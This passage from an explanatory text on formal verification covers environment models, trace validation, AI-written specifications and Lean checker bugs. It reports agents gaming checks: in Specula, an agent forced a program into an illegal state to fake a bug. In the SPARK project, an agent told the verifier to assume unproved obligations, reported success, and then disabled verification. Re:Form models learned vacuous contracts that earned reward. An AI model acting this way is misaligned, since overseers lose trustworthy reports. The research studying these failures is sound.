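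### Environment models that are only nearly right

Strict inclusion is a lot to ask of any description of a street, and a weaker result is available when traces have probabilities. Let P be the distribution of real traces with the controller in place, and Q the distribution in the environment model. The *total variation distance* between them is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any set of traces A:

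d(P, Q) = max over A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

The traces that violate a specification form one such set, V, so the bound follows directly from the definition:

|P(V) − Q(V)| ≤ d(P, Q)

If the violation rate Q(V) is 0.1% in the environment model and the distance d is 2%, the real rate can be anything up to 2.1%. If a checker proves that violations are impossible in the environment model, the real rate can still be as high as 2%, or 20 runs in every 1,000, because the proof makes Q(V) zero but does not change d. The proof would support a claim of at most one violation in a million runs only if d were also shown to be at most one in a million.

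Small errors also add up over a long run. Suppose that after any shared history, the real and modelled distributions of the next label differ by at most ε. One can then pair the two processes so that they agree at each step with probability at least 1 − ε, which gives

d ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

over n steps. With ε = 0.1% and 100 steps, this is 9.5%. An environment model that is right to one part in a thousand at every step therefore supports only a weak claim about a run of 100 steps.

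The bound is exact in the worst case, when the traces that M gets wrong are the ones that break the rule. Suppose the car enters on green and the light skips yellow once in 10,000 changes. An environment model in which the light never skips yellow gives a violation rate of zero. The distance for one crossing is 0.01%, and the real violation rate is the same because every skipped yellow puts the car in the junction on red.

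Estimating d is usually impractical because ten propositions over ten steps allow about 10³⁰ label sequences, far more than anyone could sample. Counting violations in real runs is more practical. If 3,000 independent runs show none, the violation rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. This result needs no environment model, but it applies only to conditions like those of the 3,000 runs, and a bound of one in a million would take three million runs. The distance d also depends on the controller, since a car that avoids junctions never meets the faulty light. A value of d measured with one controller is therefore a poor guide to its value with another.

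### A proof that stopped before the key was installed

In Wi-Fi security, a gap of this kind went unnoticed for more than a decade. When a device joins a network protected by WPA2, it and the access point exchange four messages, called the *four-way handshake*. Each contributes a fresh random number, and both compute a session key from the two numbers and a secret they already share. The device then installs the key and starts encrypting its traffic.

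In a talk to the Wi-Fi Alliance, the industry body for the standard, Vanhoef (2017) summarized the reasons for confidence: no attacks in over ten years, and a 2005 proof that the negotiated key stays secret. In slides for a conference the same year, Vanhoef added that the encryption protocol had its own security proof.

Vanhoef and Piessens, in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, broke the combination of the handshake and the encryption. Each packet gets a number, and the encryption is safe only if no number occurs twice under the same key. An attacker between the device and the access point blocks the fourth message of the handshake. The access point gets no reply, so it resends its third message. The device then installs the same key again and resets its packet counter, so new packets reuse old numbers. The attacker can exploit this repetition to decrypt traffic.

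The 2005 theorem remains true because the attacker never learns the session key from the handshake. The theorem covered the key's negotiation, but its model left out the key's later installation. The proof for the encryption protocol assumed that packet numbers don't repeat, which stopped being true when the counter was reset. Each proof was sound for its own model, but the attack exploited installation, the step between negotiation and encryption.

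The model used in the proof had no proposition for "this packet number has occurred before", just as the driving rules have none for "cyclist", and no transition in which a device installs an old key again. More work on the proof would not have revealed either omission. Later, when researchers knew what to include, they built a formal model that includes packet numbers and lets an attacker exploit repeated ones. Without countermeasures, the attack appears in that model as a counterexample, and the researchers proved that certain countermeasures prevent it.

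### Comparing the environment model with recordings

One remedy, called *trace validation*, is to record traces of the real system and check whether the environment model could have produced them. This tests Traces(R) ⊆ Traces(M) one trace at a time. If M can't reproduce a recorded trace, the inclusion is false, and the check shows the step where M fails to match it. A match confirms the inclusion only for that trace.

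The Carla recordings from the 2023 driving experiments could have tested the environment model's transitions in this way. A single recorded change from green to yellow would have exposed the reversed light.

Trace validation is more common for software, where a program can log its own steps. *HoldSpec* (2026), a study of payment authorisations, cites work by Howard and colleagues, who compared logs from the Confidential Consortium Framework, a platform for secure services, with the framework's formal specification and found six bugs. That approach requires access to the source code. *HoldSpec* studied another company's interface, so it could only send requests and compare the responses with its model.

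Language models now write such system models too. In *SysMoBench*, Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured how well these match the real systems. They gave language models the source code of eleven real systems and asked them to model each one in TLA⁺, a language that describes a system by its states and the actions that change them. They then added logging to the real code, ran it, and replayed the logs in the generated models. The conformance score is the share of logged actions that the TLA⁺ model reproduces without error.

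The language models of 2025 scored between 80% and 100% on a spinlock, a simple device that lets one thread at a time use a resource. On Etcd's implementation of Raft, a protocol for keeping copies of a log identical on several servers, most attempts failed before conformance could be measured, and the other two scored 7.69% and 15.38%. Some of the generated models imitated well-known TLA⁺ examples and missed what was special about the code. *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language* (2026) reports that frontier language models averaged about 46% for conformance on the benchmark and nearly 100% for syntax. It also attributes the low conformance to language models describing the textbook protocol instead of the actual program. A property verified on such a description would hold of the textbook protocol but might not hold of the program.

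Those scores are out of date. In a 2026 test on five other systems, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.8 reached 70% conformance unaided and 100% when it could compare its model with recordings and repair the model. The source of the recordings is a more lasting problem.

In *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?*, Dubray (2026) audited the payment software of a working restaurant. The software has to keep the till, the card terminal and a payment company called Finix in agreement, even when messages between them are lost or arrive late. Dubray had built the system, and Claude models had written both the payment code and the formal models for the audit. The audit's model of the till reproduced all 101 recorded steps. The environment model, which covered Finix, the network, the customers and the staff, was not tested this way, because the recordings showed only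 the till's steps.

Within this environment model, a checker confirmed that the main payment paths were correct under ordinary network failures. The audit also found seven gaps in how the software handled unusual ones. The worst occurs when an employee cancels a payment while the request to create it is still in transit. There is nothing to cancel yet, so the payment is still created and the customer can still tap a card. Finix then takes the money while the till shows a cancelled sale, and no record remains for the recovery routine to find.

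All the recordings came from an emulator, a stand-in for Finix in the same code repository. Dubray then sent a duplicate payment request to the real Finix test server. The server rejected it, as expected, but put the original payment's identifier in a different part of the reply from where the code looks for it. The code therefore couldn't recognise a duplicate, and a recovery procedure could never run. The emulator used the same wrong format as the code, so the 101 successful replays could not have revealed the error. Dubray calls this a *correlated oracle*, meaning that the test and the thing under test contain the same mistake.

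One probe of the outside system found what the whole audit had missed, which suggests that a few recordings from the real environment are more useful than many from a simulation by the same people. The probe was still limited, because it used a test server and a payment without a physical card.

The audit also shows how the size of an environment model limits what a checker can find. The first version contained a single payment attempt, so it had no trace in which a customer pays twice. When Dubray allowed two attempts, the checker found such a trace, which no recording of a single attempt could have pointed to. In it, the till wrongly reports a decline, the customer's tap goes through anyway, a member of staff tries again, and both charges succeed.

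Trace validation also doesn't detect when M is too permissive. A fully connected M reproduces every possible recording, so a perfect score may only mean that M rules nothing out. This doesn't undermine a pass, because the theorem requires only that M include the real system's behaviors. But it does produce many false counterexamples for someone looking for faults.

### Confirming a failure in the real code

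Trying to reproduce counterexamples in the real system can identify the false ones. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) use coding agents to do this in *Specula*. The agents read a program, write a TLA⁺ model and a list of properties the program should have, and compare the model with recordings. They then run a model checker. For each counterexample, an agent writes a test that forces the real program through the same sequence of events.

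The recordings alone were not enough to guide the agents, who tended to fit the model to them. In the database Kudu, for example, a server receives log entries from its leader. An agent got a recording to replay by letting the server always overwrite the end of its log, but in the altered model a delayed message could erase entries that the servers had already agreed on. The model checker revealed the mistake when it found a violation of the rule that servers never disagree about such entries. Trace validation catches models that allow too little, so checking known properties is useful for catching some that allow too much.

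Across 48 systems, Specula's agents found 249 bugs, 207 of them new. The researchers had reported 89 to the developers, who confirmed 68. Of the violations that reached the reproduction stage, 47.5% were real bugs. Another 48.8% were false alarms, which the agents used to correct the model or the properties. So even after trace validation, a counterexample was about as likely to come from a mistake in the formal description as from a fault in the program. A filter or reward that treats every counterexample as a real fault could penalize many good outputs if its environment model is no better than Specula's.

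The reliability of the reproduction step depends on the language model that carries it out. With the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6, 39 false bugs reached this stage. In 33 cases, the agent tried to reproduce the bug, failed and withdrew the claim. In the other six, it violated its instructions by forcing the running program into an illegal state to make the violation appear. The researchers saw no such cases with Opus 4.8.

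Specula also uses under-approximation, the opposite of over-approximation. To keep the search manageable, its agents make smaller models for particular scenarios, for example with server crashes switched off. Each smaller model has only some of the full model's behaviours, so any violation in it is also a violation in the full model. But the full model may contain a violation even if the smaller one passes, because a fault may occur only when a server crashes. Leaving behaviours out is therefore a bad way to certify a plan, though it is reasonable for finding bugs. A reader told only that "the model checker found no violation" can't tell whether the model left behaviours out.

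Reproducing counterexamples cannot reveal a behaviour that the model lacks, because the checker produces no counterexample for it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their models may still differ from the code in undetected ways, and that a bug that depends on such a difference will stay hidden.

### Watching the assumptions during operation

A system can also test its environment model while it runs. Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer's ModelPlex method (2014) derives runtime monitors for computer-controlled physical systems from a verified model. One monitor checks whether the model allows the change between each pair of successive measurements. Another checks the controller's chosen action before it takes effect. If either check fails, a simpler fallback controller takes over, for example by braking.

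The first monitor checks the second condition of Clarke and colleagues only on the steps that actually occur, so nobody has to show that every possible real step has a counterpart in M. As long as no alarm has sounded, each step so far has had a counterpart, so the run so far is the beginning of a trace of M and violates no safety property proved for M. The comparison of tool results with tool contracts in He and colleagues' airline agent works the same way.

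At the traffic light, the monitor would remember the last colour and raise an alarm when red directly follows green. That is too late for a car that entered on green, because it is already in the junction. ModelPlex has a third kind of monitor for such cases. Before each action, it checks whether the next state would still be safe if the surroundings deviated from the model by up to a stated amount, and it intervenes if not. Somebody has to choose that amount, and a larger deviation can still cause an accident.

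A monitor checks only the measurements it receives, so sensor errors can hide a deviation or make one appear where there is none, and the monitor raises no alarm about a cyclist if no proposition refers to cyclists. If M is fully connected, it allows every change, so the monitor has no deviation to detect. It also cannot detect violations of fairness assumptions unless engineers replace those assumptions with deadlines, such as requiring a light to change within three minutes.

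After an alarm, the original proof no longer applies, and safety depends on a fallback that must work in conditions outside the environment model. In Dubray's restaurant software, for example, a till that can't settle a payment falls back on writing a note in the local database so that a later routine can find the charge. If the database is down, the till can't write the note, and a charge that goes through late can still be lost.

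## When a specification asks for less than was meant

An accurate environment model doesn't help if the formula itself permits an accident. One of the 15 rules in the 2023 driving experiments was

□(pedestrian → ◇stop)

Like the stop-sign rule, it has no deadline, so a car that hits the pedestrian and stops a minute later satisfies it.

Some temporal logics allow a time limit on an operator. The rule □(pedestrian → ◇[0,2] stop) requires the car to stop within two seconds whenever a pedestrian is present. This rules out a late stop, but the car can still creep towards the pedestrian as long as it halts briefly every two seconds.

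A stricter version is □(pedestrian in front → stop), which requires the car to be stopped whenever someone is in front of it. A controller can satisfy this in an environment model where every action succeeds immediately. A real car can't stop instantly when someone steps out a metre ahead, so engineers would want a rule that limits speed according to how close a person might appear. The ten driving propositions don't include speed or distance, so nobody can write that rule without adding to them. A parked car satisfies every version, so the specification must also require the car to complete its journey.

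### Four kinds of fault

Let Φ be the set of traces the specification permits, and let A be the set people would accept. The specification premise is that Φ ⊆ A.

A specification is *too weak* if it permits all acceptable behaviour but also some unacceptable behaviour, as the original pedestrian rule does. A specification is *wrong* if it excludes some acceptable behaviour and requires something else instead, like a traffic rule with the colours swapped.

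A rule passes *vacuously* when the condition that triggers it never occurs. If the environment model has no state with a pedestrian, every controller satisfies the rule about stopping for pedestrians, even one that never stops. The same rule may work well in another environment model. Program contracts can have this fault too. The precondition `requires false` allows no input, so the verifier has nothing to check.

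A specification *leaks the answer* if it contains a solution that the output can copy. If it still describes the requirement exactly, a filter that uses it lets through only correct programs. But rewarding a language model for copying doesn't teach it to solve the problem, and a high score doesn't show that it can.

### High rewards for programs that do nothing useful

Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model, to write Dafny programs. The tasks were Dafny versions of programming exercises from the APPS collection, each with an English description, a contract and an empty method body to fill in. The reward was 1 if the program verified, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 if it changed the contract or used a known trick to bypass verification. The reward therefore included a check much like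 Ma and colleagues' audit.

On 265 tasks held out of training, the average reward rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. Allowing for the partial credit, between 53% and 58% of the programs verified at the peak.

Tan then read the logged programs for five of these tasks. In one, called Cowbell Packing, the only postcondition was `result >= 0`, and the program returned 0. In another, about the area of a farm, the contract required the result to equal the output of a helper function that computed `a * b - a - b + 1`, and the program called the helper. An audit would find no tampering in either case, because the tasks were faulty from the start.

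Five tasks are too few to show how much of the 0.581 came from such faults. To build a cleaner dataset, Tan started with all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the benchmark that supplied the APPS versions. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each task from 0 to 3 on difficulty, leakage, and how faithfully the contract matched the English description. The filter kept 1,149 tasks, including only 196 of the 677 from APPS, the lowest share of any source. Some of the rejected tasks may only have been too easy, so the rejection rate is not an error rate for the contracts. The faithfulness scores also depend on another language model's reading of the description.

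Tan trained on the filtered tasks twice, first with one attempt per task and later with up to four attempts, with the verifier's error messages given between attempts.

| Run | Language model | Measure on held-out tasks | Before | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS tasks, one attempt | Qwen2.5-7B | Average reward | 0.022 | 0.581 | 0.539 |
| Filtered tasks, one attempt | Qwen2.5-7B | Average reward | 0.003 | 0.247 | 0.097 |
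| Filtered tasks, up to four attempts | Qwen3-30B | Share of tasks verified | 5.4% | 32.5% | 31.1% |

The thesis's abstract describes the last two runs as an improvement in the verified pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%. But the 9.7% is the final reward of a smaller language model given one attempt, while the 31.1% is the pass rate of a larger model given four attempts. The 9.7% isn't a pass rate, since a run in which 97% of programs compiled and none verified would also score 0.097. Within the four-attempt run, the pass rate rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. The thesis says the two runs differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the verifier's messages. In the logged held-out episodes, 87 of the 90 successes came on the first attempt, so the messages rarely led to a successful repair.

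The drop from 0.581 to 0.247 shows that the first figure was a poor guide to how well the language model could write verified programs. The drop reflects more than the effect of the faulty contracts, though, because the filtered tasks also came from more sources and excluded the easiest ones.

Filtering also made training harder, because more groups of answers failed together and gave the language model no training signal. Tan notes that if each of K answers passes with probability p, the chance that a group contains both passes and failures is 1 − pᴷ − (1 − p)ᴷ. For eight answers and a pass rate of 1%, that is about 8%. Weak contracts had produced plenty of passes, but many of them reinforced the wrong behavior.

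### Verified code that could not talk to its peers

Similar gaps occur beyond the APPS exercises, in software that has to work with other people's programs. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) reports on coding agents that wrote about 78,000 lines of security software at the German company secunet. The agents used SPARK, a subset of the Ada programming language designed for verification, and wrote nearly all of the code, contracts and proofs. A human supervisor gave general direction and reviewed the specifications. SPARK's verifier, GNATprove, proved all 49,280 obligations.

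Those proofs establish different things for different modules. For a few components, such as the AES cipher, GNATprove showed that the code computes the specified function. For the newer encryption schemes designed to resist quantum computers, and for whole network protocols, it showed only that the code has no run-time errors, such as reading outside an array, so the code could still compute the wrong answer.

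One of the newer schemes, FrodoKEM, comes in several sizes called parameter sets. The agent's encoder always packed two bits of the message into each coefficient, which is correct only for the smallest set. Every obligation passed, and so did that set's known-answer tests, which compare the program's output with published results. The tests for the larger sets revealed the fault. Philipp presents this as a correct proof of a wrong specification. But the FrodoKEM proof covered only run-time errors, so the specification was also too weak to define the encoder's correct output.

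The other fault was in SSH, a protocol for secure remote login. Both sides derive their session keys by hashing four fields in a fixed order, and the agent had swapped two of them:

| | Fields in order |
|---|---|
| SSH standard | K, H, X, session identifier |
| Agent's code | K, X, H, session identifier |

The opening handshake appeared to work because it doesn't depend on this step. The first encrypted packet then failed against OpenSSH, a widely used independent implementation. No proof obligation covered the order of the fields, so the proof didn't rule out this error. Testing the code against a second copy of itself would probably have missed the error, since both copies would derive the same wrong keys. Dubray's payment emulator similarly missed an error that it shared with the code it was testing.

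Both cases relied on a comparison with something from outside the project, official test results for FrodoKEM and other people's code for SSH. Philipp warns that an agent that misreads a standard can repeat the mistake in its own tests, and suggests that standards bodies publish formal specifications alongside the prose. The swapped fields would then make a proof fail, provided the published specification was right.

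The agent also weakened the check. While working on another encryption scheme, ML-KEM, it couldn't prove some obligations, so it set GNATprove to assume them and reported success. The supervisor noticed, and the agent's instructions now forbid this. The agent then began excluding code from verification with the setting `SPARK_Mode => Off`. An automatic ban wasn't practical because some code, such as code that handles network sockets, legitimately needs that setting. Enforcement therefore depends on the agent's instructions and human review.

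Philipp estimates the labour saving at roughly 20 to 40 times, based on a single comparison between six hours of supervision for FrodoKEM and about six weeks of work for a junior developer. When code and proofs take so little labour, checking the specification against the standard becomes a larger share of the remaining work.

### Comparing a specification with a reference

Language models can also write the specifications. *Re:Form* (Yan, Che et al., 2025) gave them Dafny programs without contracts and rewarded them for contracts that the verifier could prove. The models learned to leave out anything hard to prove and to add statements that are always true, such as `ensures -1.111 == -1.111`.

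The researchers therefore added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference specification. Call the reference precondition and postcondition P and Q, and the generated ones P′ and Q′. Dafny has to prove

P ⇒ P′  and  P ⇒ (Q′ ⇒ Q)

The first condition means that the generated contract allows every input that the reference allows, which excludes `requires false`. The second means that, on those inputs, the generated contract guarantees at least as much about the result as the reference does. An impossible postcondition would meet the second condition, but then the program would fail to verify.

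Before reinforcement learning, 62.9% of the specifications written by the largest language model (14 billion parameters) verified, and 34.2% were at least as strong as the reference. Rewarding verification alone raised these figures to 92.6% and 37.3%, so nearly all of the gain was in specifications weaker than the reference. With the added reward, the figures were 85.9% and 55.3%. In the smallest model, the added reward cut the verification rate from 92.8% to 65.8% but raised the share at least as strong as the reference from 20.7% to 30.1%. In both cases, choosing a reward by verification rate alone would have favored the one that produced fewer strong specifications.

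Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the reference specifications for existing programs and repaired them until they verified. A reference can therefore be weak, and a generated specification gets the full score just by matching the reference. Yan and colleagues point out that their language models sometimes write a stronger specification than the reference. In one of their examples, a program searches a grid for a princess. The reference assumes that there is one, while the generated specification also covers a grid without one by letting the program return (−1, −1). As printed, though, the generated specification also permits (−1, 3), which is not a position on the grid and which the reference forbids.

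### Testing a specification with wrong answers

*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards specifications for rejecting wrong answers. The method runs a program on an input, records the answer, and prompts a language model for plausible wrong answers to the same input. The score is the share of these *negative tests* that the specification rejects.

Their example is a program that returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. A weak specification allows only non-empty lists and requires only that the result be at least as large as every element. A stronger one allows empty lists and also requires that the result for a non-empty list be one of its elements.

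| Input | Program's answer | Altered answer | Weak specification | Stronger specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 14 | Accepts | Rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 100 | Accepts | Rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 3 | Rejects | Rejects |
| Empty list | −1 | 99 | Accepts | Accepts |

The weak specification scores 1/4 and the stronger one 3/4. A specification that compiles and verifies earns half of the total reward, and the other half is multiplied by its score, so the totals are 0.625 and 0.875. The stronger specification can still score higher by defining what happens with an empty list.

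A second example shows how a weak reference can stop learning too early. A program searches a list for a name and returns true or false. The reference specification requires the name to be in the list whenever the program returns true, so a program that always returns false satisfies it. This specification rejects two of eight negative tests. Training with a reward like that of Yan and colleagues produced a specification that also requires the program to return true when the name comes first in the list. That specification rejects five tests and already earns the full reward because it is stronger than the reference. Training with negative tests produced the complete rule, which requires the program to return true exactly when the name is in the list and rejects all eight tests.

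Huang and colleagues compared the two rewards on 232 longer programs. Specifications from a language model with 7 billion parameters rejected 18.2% of the negative tests before reinforcement learning, 17.6% after training with the reference and 24.3% after training with the tests. The share that verified also rose, from about 5.4% to 10.4% with the tests, possibly in part because a weak contract on one method can block the proof of another method that calls it. The gains were small, and even the best of the three versions accepted most of the wrong answers.

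The verifier is still necessary. When the researchers trained a smaller language model without the reward for verification, its specifications rejected more negative tests, but fewer specifications passed verification than before training. A specification that rejects everything gets a perfect score on negative tests, and only the verifier would detect that it also rejects correct answers.

Here the specification is compared with the program itself. If the program has a bug and returns the first number in the list instead of the largest, a negative test may treat the largest number as a wrong answer. Huang and colleagues state that their score measures how closely a specification describes the program, not what someone wanted the program to do. This makes the score useful for documenting code that people already trust, but much less useful when the same language model has just written the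 code. For a task like Cowbell Packing, the right answers would have to come from the original problem, and then almost any wrong answer would have shown that `result >= 0` was too weak.

### Looking for parts that never matter

Vacuity detection replaces part of a formula with "false" and runs the checker again. It needs no reference specification or right answers. If the formula still holds, that part made no difference to the verdict. Replacing "stop" in the pedestrian rule gives □(pedestrian → ◇false), which is equivalent to □¬pedestrian. If this holds, no pedestrian ever appears in the environment model, and the original pass was vacuous. *LASA* (2025), a study of hardware verification, gives an equivalent example, in which the rule that every request is answered holds because no request is ever sent.

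The method also finds redundant parts. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) considers the formula

◇[0,10](speed > 100 ∨ ◇[0,10] speed > 80)

The first condition never matters, because a speed above 100 is also above 80. The author of the formula probably meant something else.

*Verifying Verified Code* (Priya, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) applied vacuity detection and other checks to a C library from Amazon that already had 169 verification tasks. A year of work turned up no new bugs in the library but several in its specifications. One assertion could run only if *a* was both less than *b* − 5 and at least *b* + 5, which is impossible, so the verifier had never tested it. Vacuity detection found this error. Amazon's check of which lines the verification reached had missed it, possibly for years.

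Two of the other errors were not vacuous. One was a definition of a valid buffer that was too weak, because it allowed a buffer of length zero to record a nonzero capacity without having any memory. After the researchers reported this, Amazon reviewed its specifications and found many similar problems. The other error was in a simplified stand-in for a function that deletes an entry from a table. The stand-in didn't reduce the count of entries, and this concealed another mistake in the specification that relied on it.

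Vacuity detection would not have flagged the contract for Cowbell Packing. Replacing `result >= 0` with "false" makes verification fail, so the condition counts as meaningful. The pedestrian rule also passes in any environment model where pedestrians appear and cars sometimes fail to stop. The method checks only whether each part of a formula affects the verdict, so a rule can pass while requiring far too little. Priya and colleagues also had practical problems with the method in the Amazon study, where duplicated code caused false warnings and the compiler sometimes deleted unreachable assertions before the tool could report them.

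According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), vacuity detection is now standard in commercial model checkers, but there is no equivalent for the commands and test suites normally used to judge whether an AI agent's work is acceptable.

### Asking people whether the specification is right

None of these methods involves the person who had the requirement. One way to involve them is to translate the formula back into ordinary language and ask whether it matches what they meant. Clover, a system described by Huang and colleagues, automates part of this comparison by generating code, formal annotations and a prose description together and checking that they agree. However, a single language model can introduce the same misunderstanding into all three. A translator may also write the meaning it expects instead of what the formula states. For example, "The car stops for pedestrians" is a natural translation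 of □(pedestrian → ◇stop), but it hides the formula's lack of a deadline. A more literal translation would be "After a pedestrian appears, the car stops at some time, with no limit on how late."

Translating prose into formal specifications can also lose information. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to add specifications to 303 C functions, starting from either a prose description or a formal contract. In 116 of the 2,727 results, the new contract was weaker than the original description or contract, and 114 of these had started from prose. When two of the researchers independently judged whether a contract had kept its meaning, their agreement was only 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, mostly because the prose was ambiguous.

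Reading the formulas directly is no easier. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 people sets of temporal-logic constraints for an agent in a game of capture the flag. The participants judged whether the constraints would keep the agent safe and let it finish its task, and they were right 45% of the time on average. They tended to approve, which helped them with valid specifications and hurt them with invalid ones. For a reviewer who has to stop bad specifications, this bias is more dangerous than a tendency to reject. Participants were also about as confident when wrong as when right, and those with experience in formal methods were especially prone to overconfidence.

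Notation can help. *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) reports a study in which 20 people with technical backgrounds answered 65.0% of questions correctly with standard formulas and 86.3% with a version that splits a task into levels. The researchers excluded people who did badly overall, so a less selected group would probably score lower with both notations.

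Reviewers have done better with narrower questions. Philipp's supervisor could look for assumptions that had no proof, and the experts who approved the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis had one well-known definition to read. A model checker can make the pedestrian rule easier to judge in the same way. When someone uses it to check whether every trace that satisfies the rule also satisfies □(pedestrian in front → ¬go straight), it returns a trace in which the car drives at the pedestrian and stops later. A reader can reject that trace without knowing temporal logic, but someone must first think of the property to check.

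## Errors in checkers and in the code around a proof

Even when a specification expresses exactly what people want, a pass provides little assurance if the checker accepted an invalid proof or the program that runs differs from the one it checked. Both are errors in the trusted base.

### From a proof to a running program

A program that a language model has written and proved correct in Lean depends on several layers:

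- The *front end* reads the text, runs the proof-finding automation and builds a complete proof term.
- The *kernel* checks that term.
- The *compiler* turns the program into machine code and discards the proof.
- The *runtime* is a library that handles memory and files for the compiled program.
- The *hardware* executes the machine code.
- *Neighbouring code*, such as a parser for incoming files, works alongside the verified part but has no proof of its own.

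The kernel should reject whatever the front end gets wrong, but a training script often reads the front end's messages and counts a proof as correct if no errors are reported. A fault in the front end can then let an unfinished proof pass, even if the kernel works correctly.

The other layers matter when the program runs, because its machine code calls a runtime and neighbouring code that the theorem may not cover.

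### Proofs that never reached the kernel

Programs that search for proofs often send them to Lean one step at a time, through a tool called the Lean REPL. In *LeanTree*, Kripner, Šustr and Straka (2025) found that the tool's step-by-step mode did not use Lean's kernel. It accepted 12 incorrect proofs from their prover on MiniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems. The paper prints one of these proofs, which Lean itself rejects.

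An update in April 2025 made the REPL check the whole proof after every step. That stopped the false passes, but the REPL then rejected correct proofs that split into branches, because when it checked a step in one branch, the other always appeared unfinished. Kripner and colleagues instead check only what each step adds, and also run every finished proof through Lean.

A similar fault affected published results. DeepSeek trained the language model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 by reinforcement learning to write Lean proofs. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) report that at least three of the model's claimed proofs were invalid, one for a MiniF2F problem and two for PutnamBench, a set of problems from an American university competition.

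These proofs used a command that searches Lean's library for a useful lemma. The command is meant for interactive work and leaves a placeholder where the proof should be. Lean normally warns about placeholders, but here a second error stopped the front end before it could issue the warning or send the theorem to the kernel. The front end therefore reported no errors, and the evaluation recorded the problem as solved. Lean 4.20.0 fixed the bug.

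Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, measured how much such proofs can distort a score. They ran the smaller, 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on 659 PutnamBench problems. The model either wrote whole proofs independently or took part in a tree search guided by Lean's checks. For every proof that compiled, they then had Lean list the theorem's *axioms*, the statements it relies on without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs three standard axioms, and the placeholder appears in the list as an extra one.

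| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before the audit | Solved after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proofs | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Whole proofs | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

Between 31% and 44% of the apparent solutions were false. With whole proofs, quadrupling the number of attempts raised the apparent number of solved problems by five but the true number by one. The audit also moved another prover, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, ahead of DeepSeek. Goedel-Prover solved 36 problems by tree search with 128 attempts, while DeepSeek's count fell from 44 to 25 after the audit. The audit found no false proofs from Goedel-Prover or from a third prover, Kimina-Prover, on any benchmark.

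Listing a theorem's axioms takes little effort, and it would also have exposed the problem in the published DeepSeek proofs. If the front end drops a theorem, asking for its axioms produces an error. But Rute (2025) pointed out in a discussion among Lean users that the command that lists axioms is part of Lean's user interface and can have bugs of its own, and wanted a validation tool that doesn't rely on it.

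### The comparator

Lean's automation is ordinary program code, and a proof file can include its own. Processing someone else's proof file can therefore run code they wrote, which could change how Lean interprets the theorem or damage the computer. For proofs that might be malicious, Lean's manual recommends a tool called *comparator* as the "gold standard".

The comparator takes one file, containing the statement, from the person who wants the proof and another from the prover. It processes the prover's file in a sandbox, which limits what the file's code can do, and exports the theorem and proof. It then checks that the theorem matches the original statement, that it uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts the proof.

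According to its documentation, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, this guarantee assumes that the sandbox works, the kernel is correct, and nobody has compiled the prover's file beforehand, because doing so could already have tampered with the trusted file.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues list the DeepSeek bug among the problems the comparator doesn't address. That seems too pessimistic, since a tool that compares exported theorems should detect a missing one. The assumption about the kernel turned out to be the more serious weakness.

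### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two kernel bugs within a week. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026), exploiting it required malicious code in the same process as the kernel, and such code could already cheat in cruder ways. The bug did not affect the comparator.

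The second bug led Lean's kernel to accept an invalid proof. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. The kernel accepted the disproof, which contained no placeholder.

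The developers traced the error to how the kernel handles certain user-defined data types, according to extracts from their postmortem that skybrian posted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. When one type is nested inside another, the kernel builds an auxiliary type. During this construction, it dropped some parameters before checking them. An ill-formed expression in one of those parameters could lead to a contradiction, from which any statement follows.

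The front end does check those parameters, so an exploit has to bypass it and send the definition straight to the kernel. This reverses the usual roles, in which the kernel catches the front end's mistakes. The developers describe the bug as an error in the implementation, not in Lean's underlying logic. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July. The developers had a fix an hour later.

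Listing the axioms could not have exposed the disproof, because a proof that exploits a kernel bug needs no extra axiom. A second kernel, the obvious remedy, also accepted the disproof. It was a week-old version of nanoda, Chris Bailey's independent kernel written in Rust, which did check the parameters that Lean's kernel missed.

That version of nanoda had an unrelated bug, a missing check on a type name in another kind of expression. The disproof contained an expression of that kind in a place that Lean's official kernel did not check, so the kernel accepted the disproof. Nanoda checked the expression but wrongly approved it. Nanoda's developers had already fixed the bug, so the current version would have rejected the disproof.

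Probabilities for accidental errors are a poor guide to a case like this. If two kernels each independently accepted one faulty proof in a million, both would accept the same faulty proof only once in a trillion. But a proof built to exploit both kernels needs only one usable bug in each. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the language model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested another explanation, that language models capable of finding the Lean bug had recently become available.

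### How independent the other kernels are

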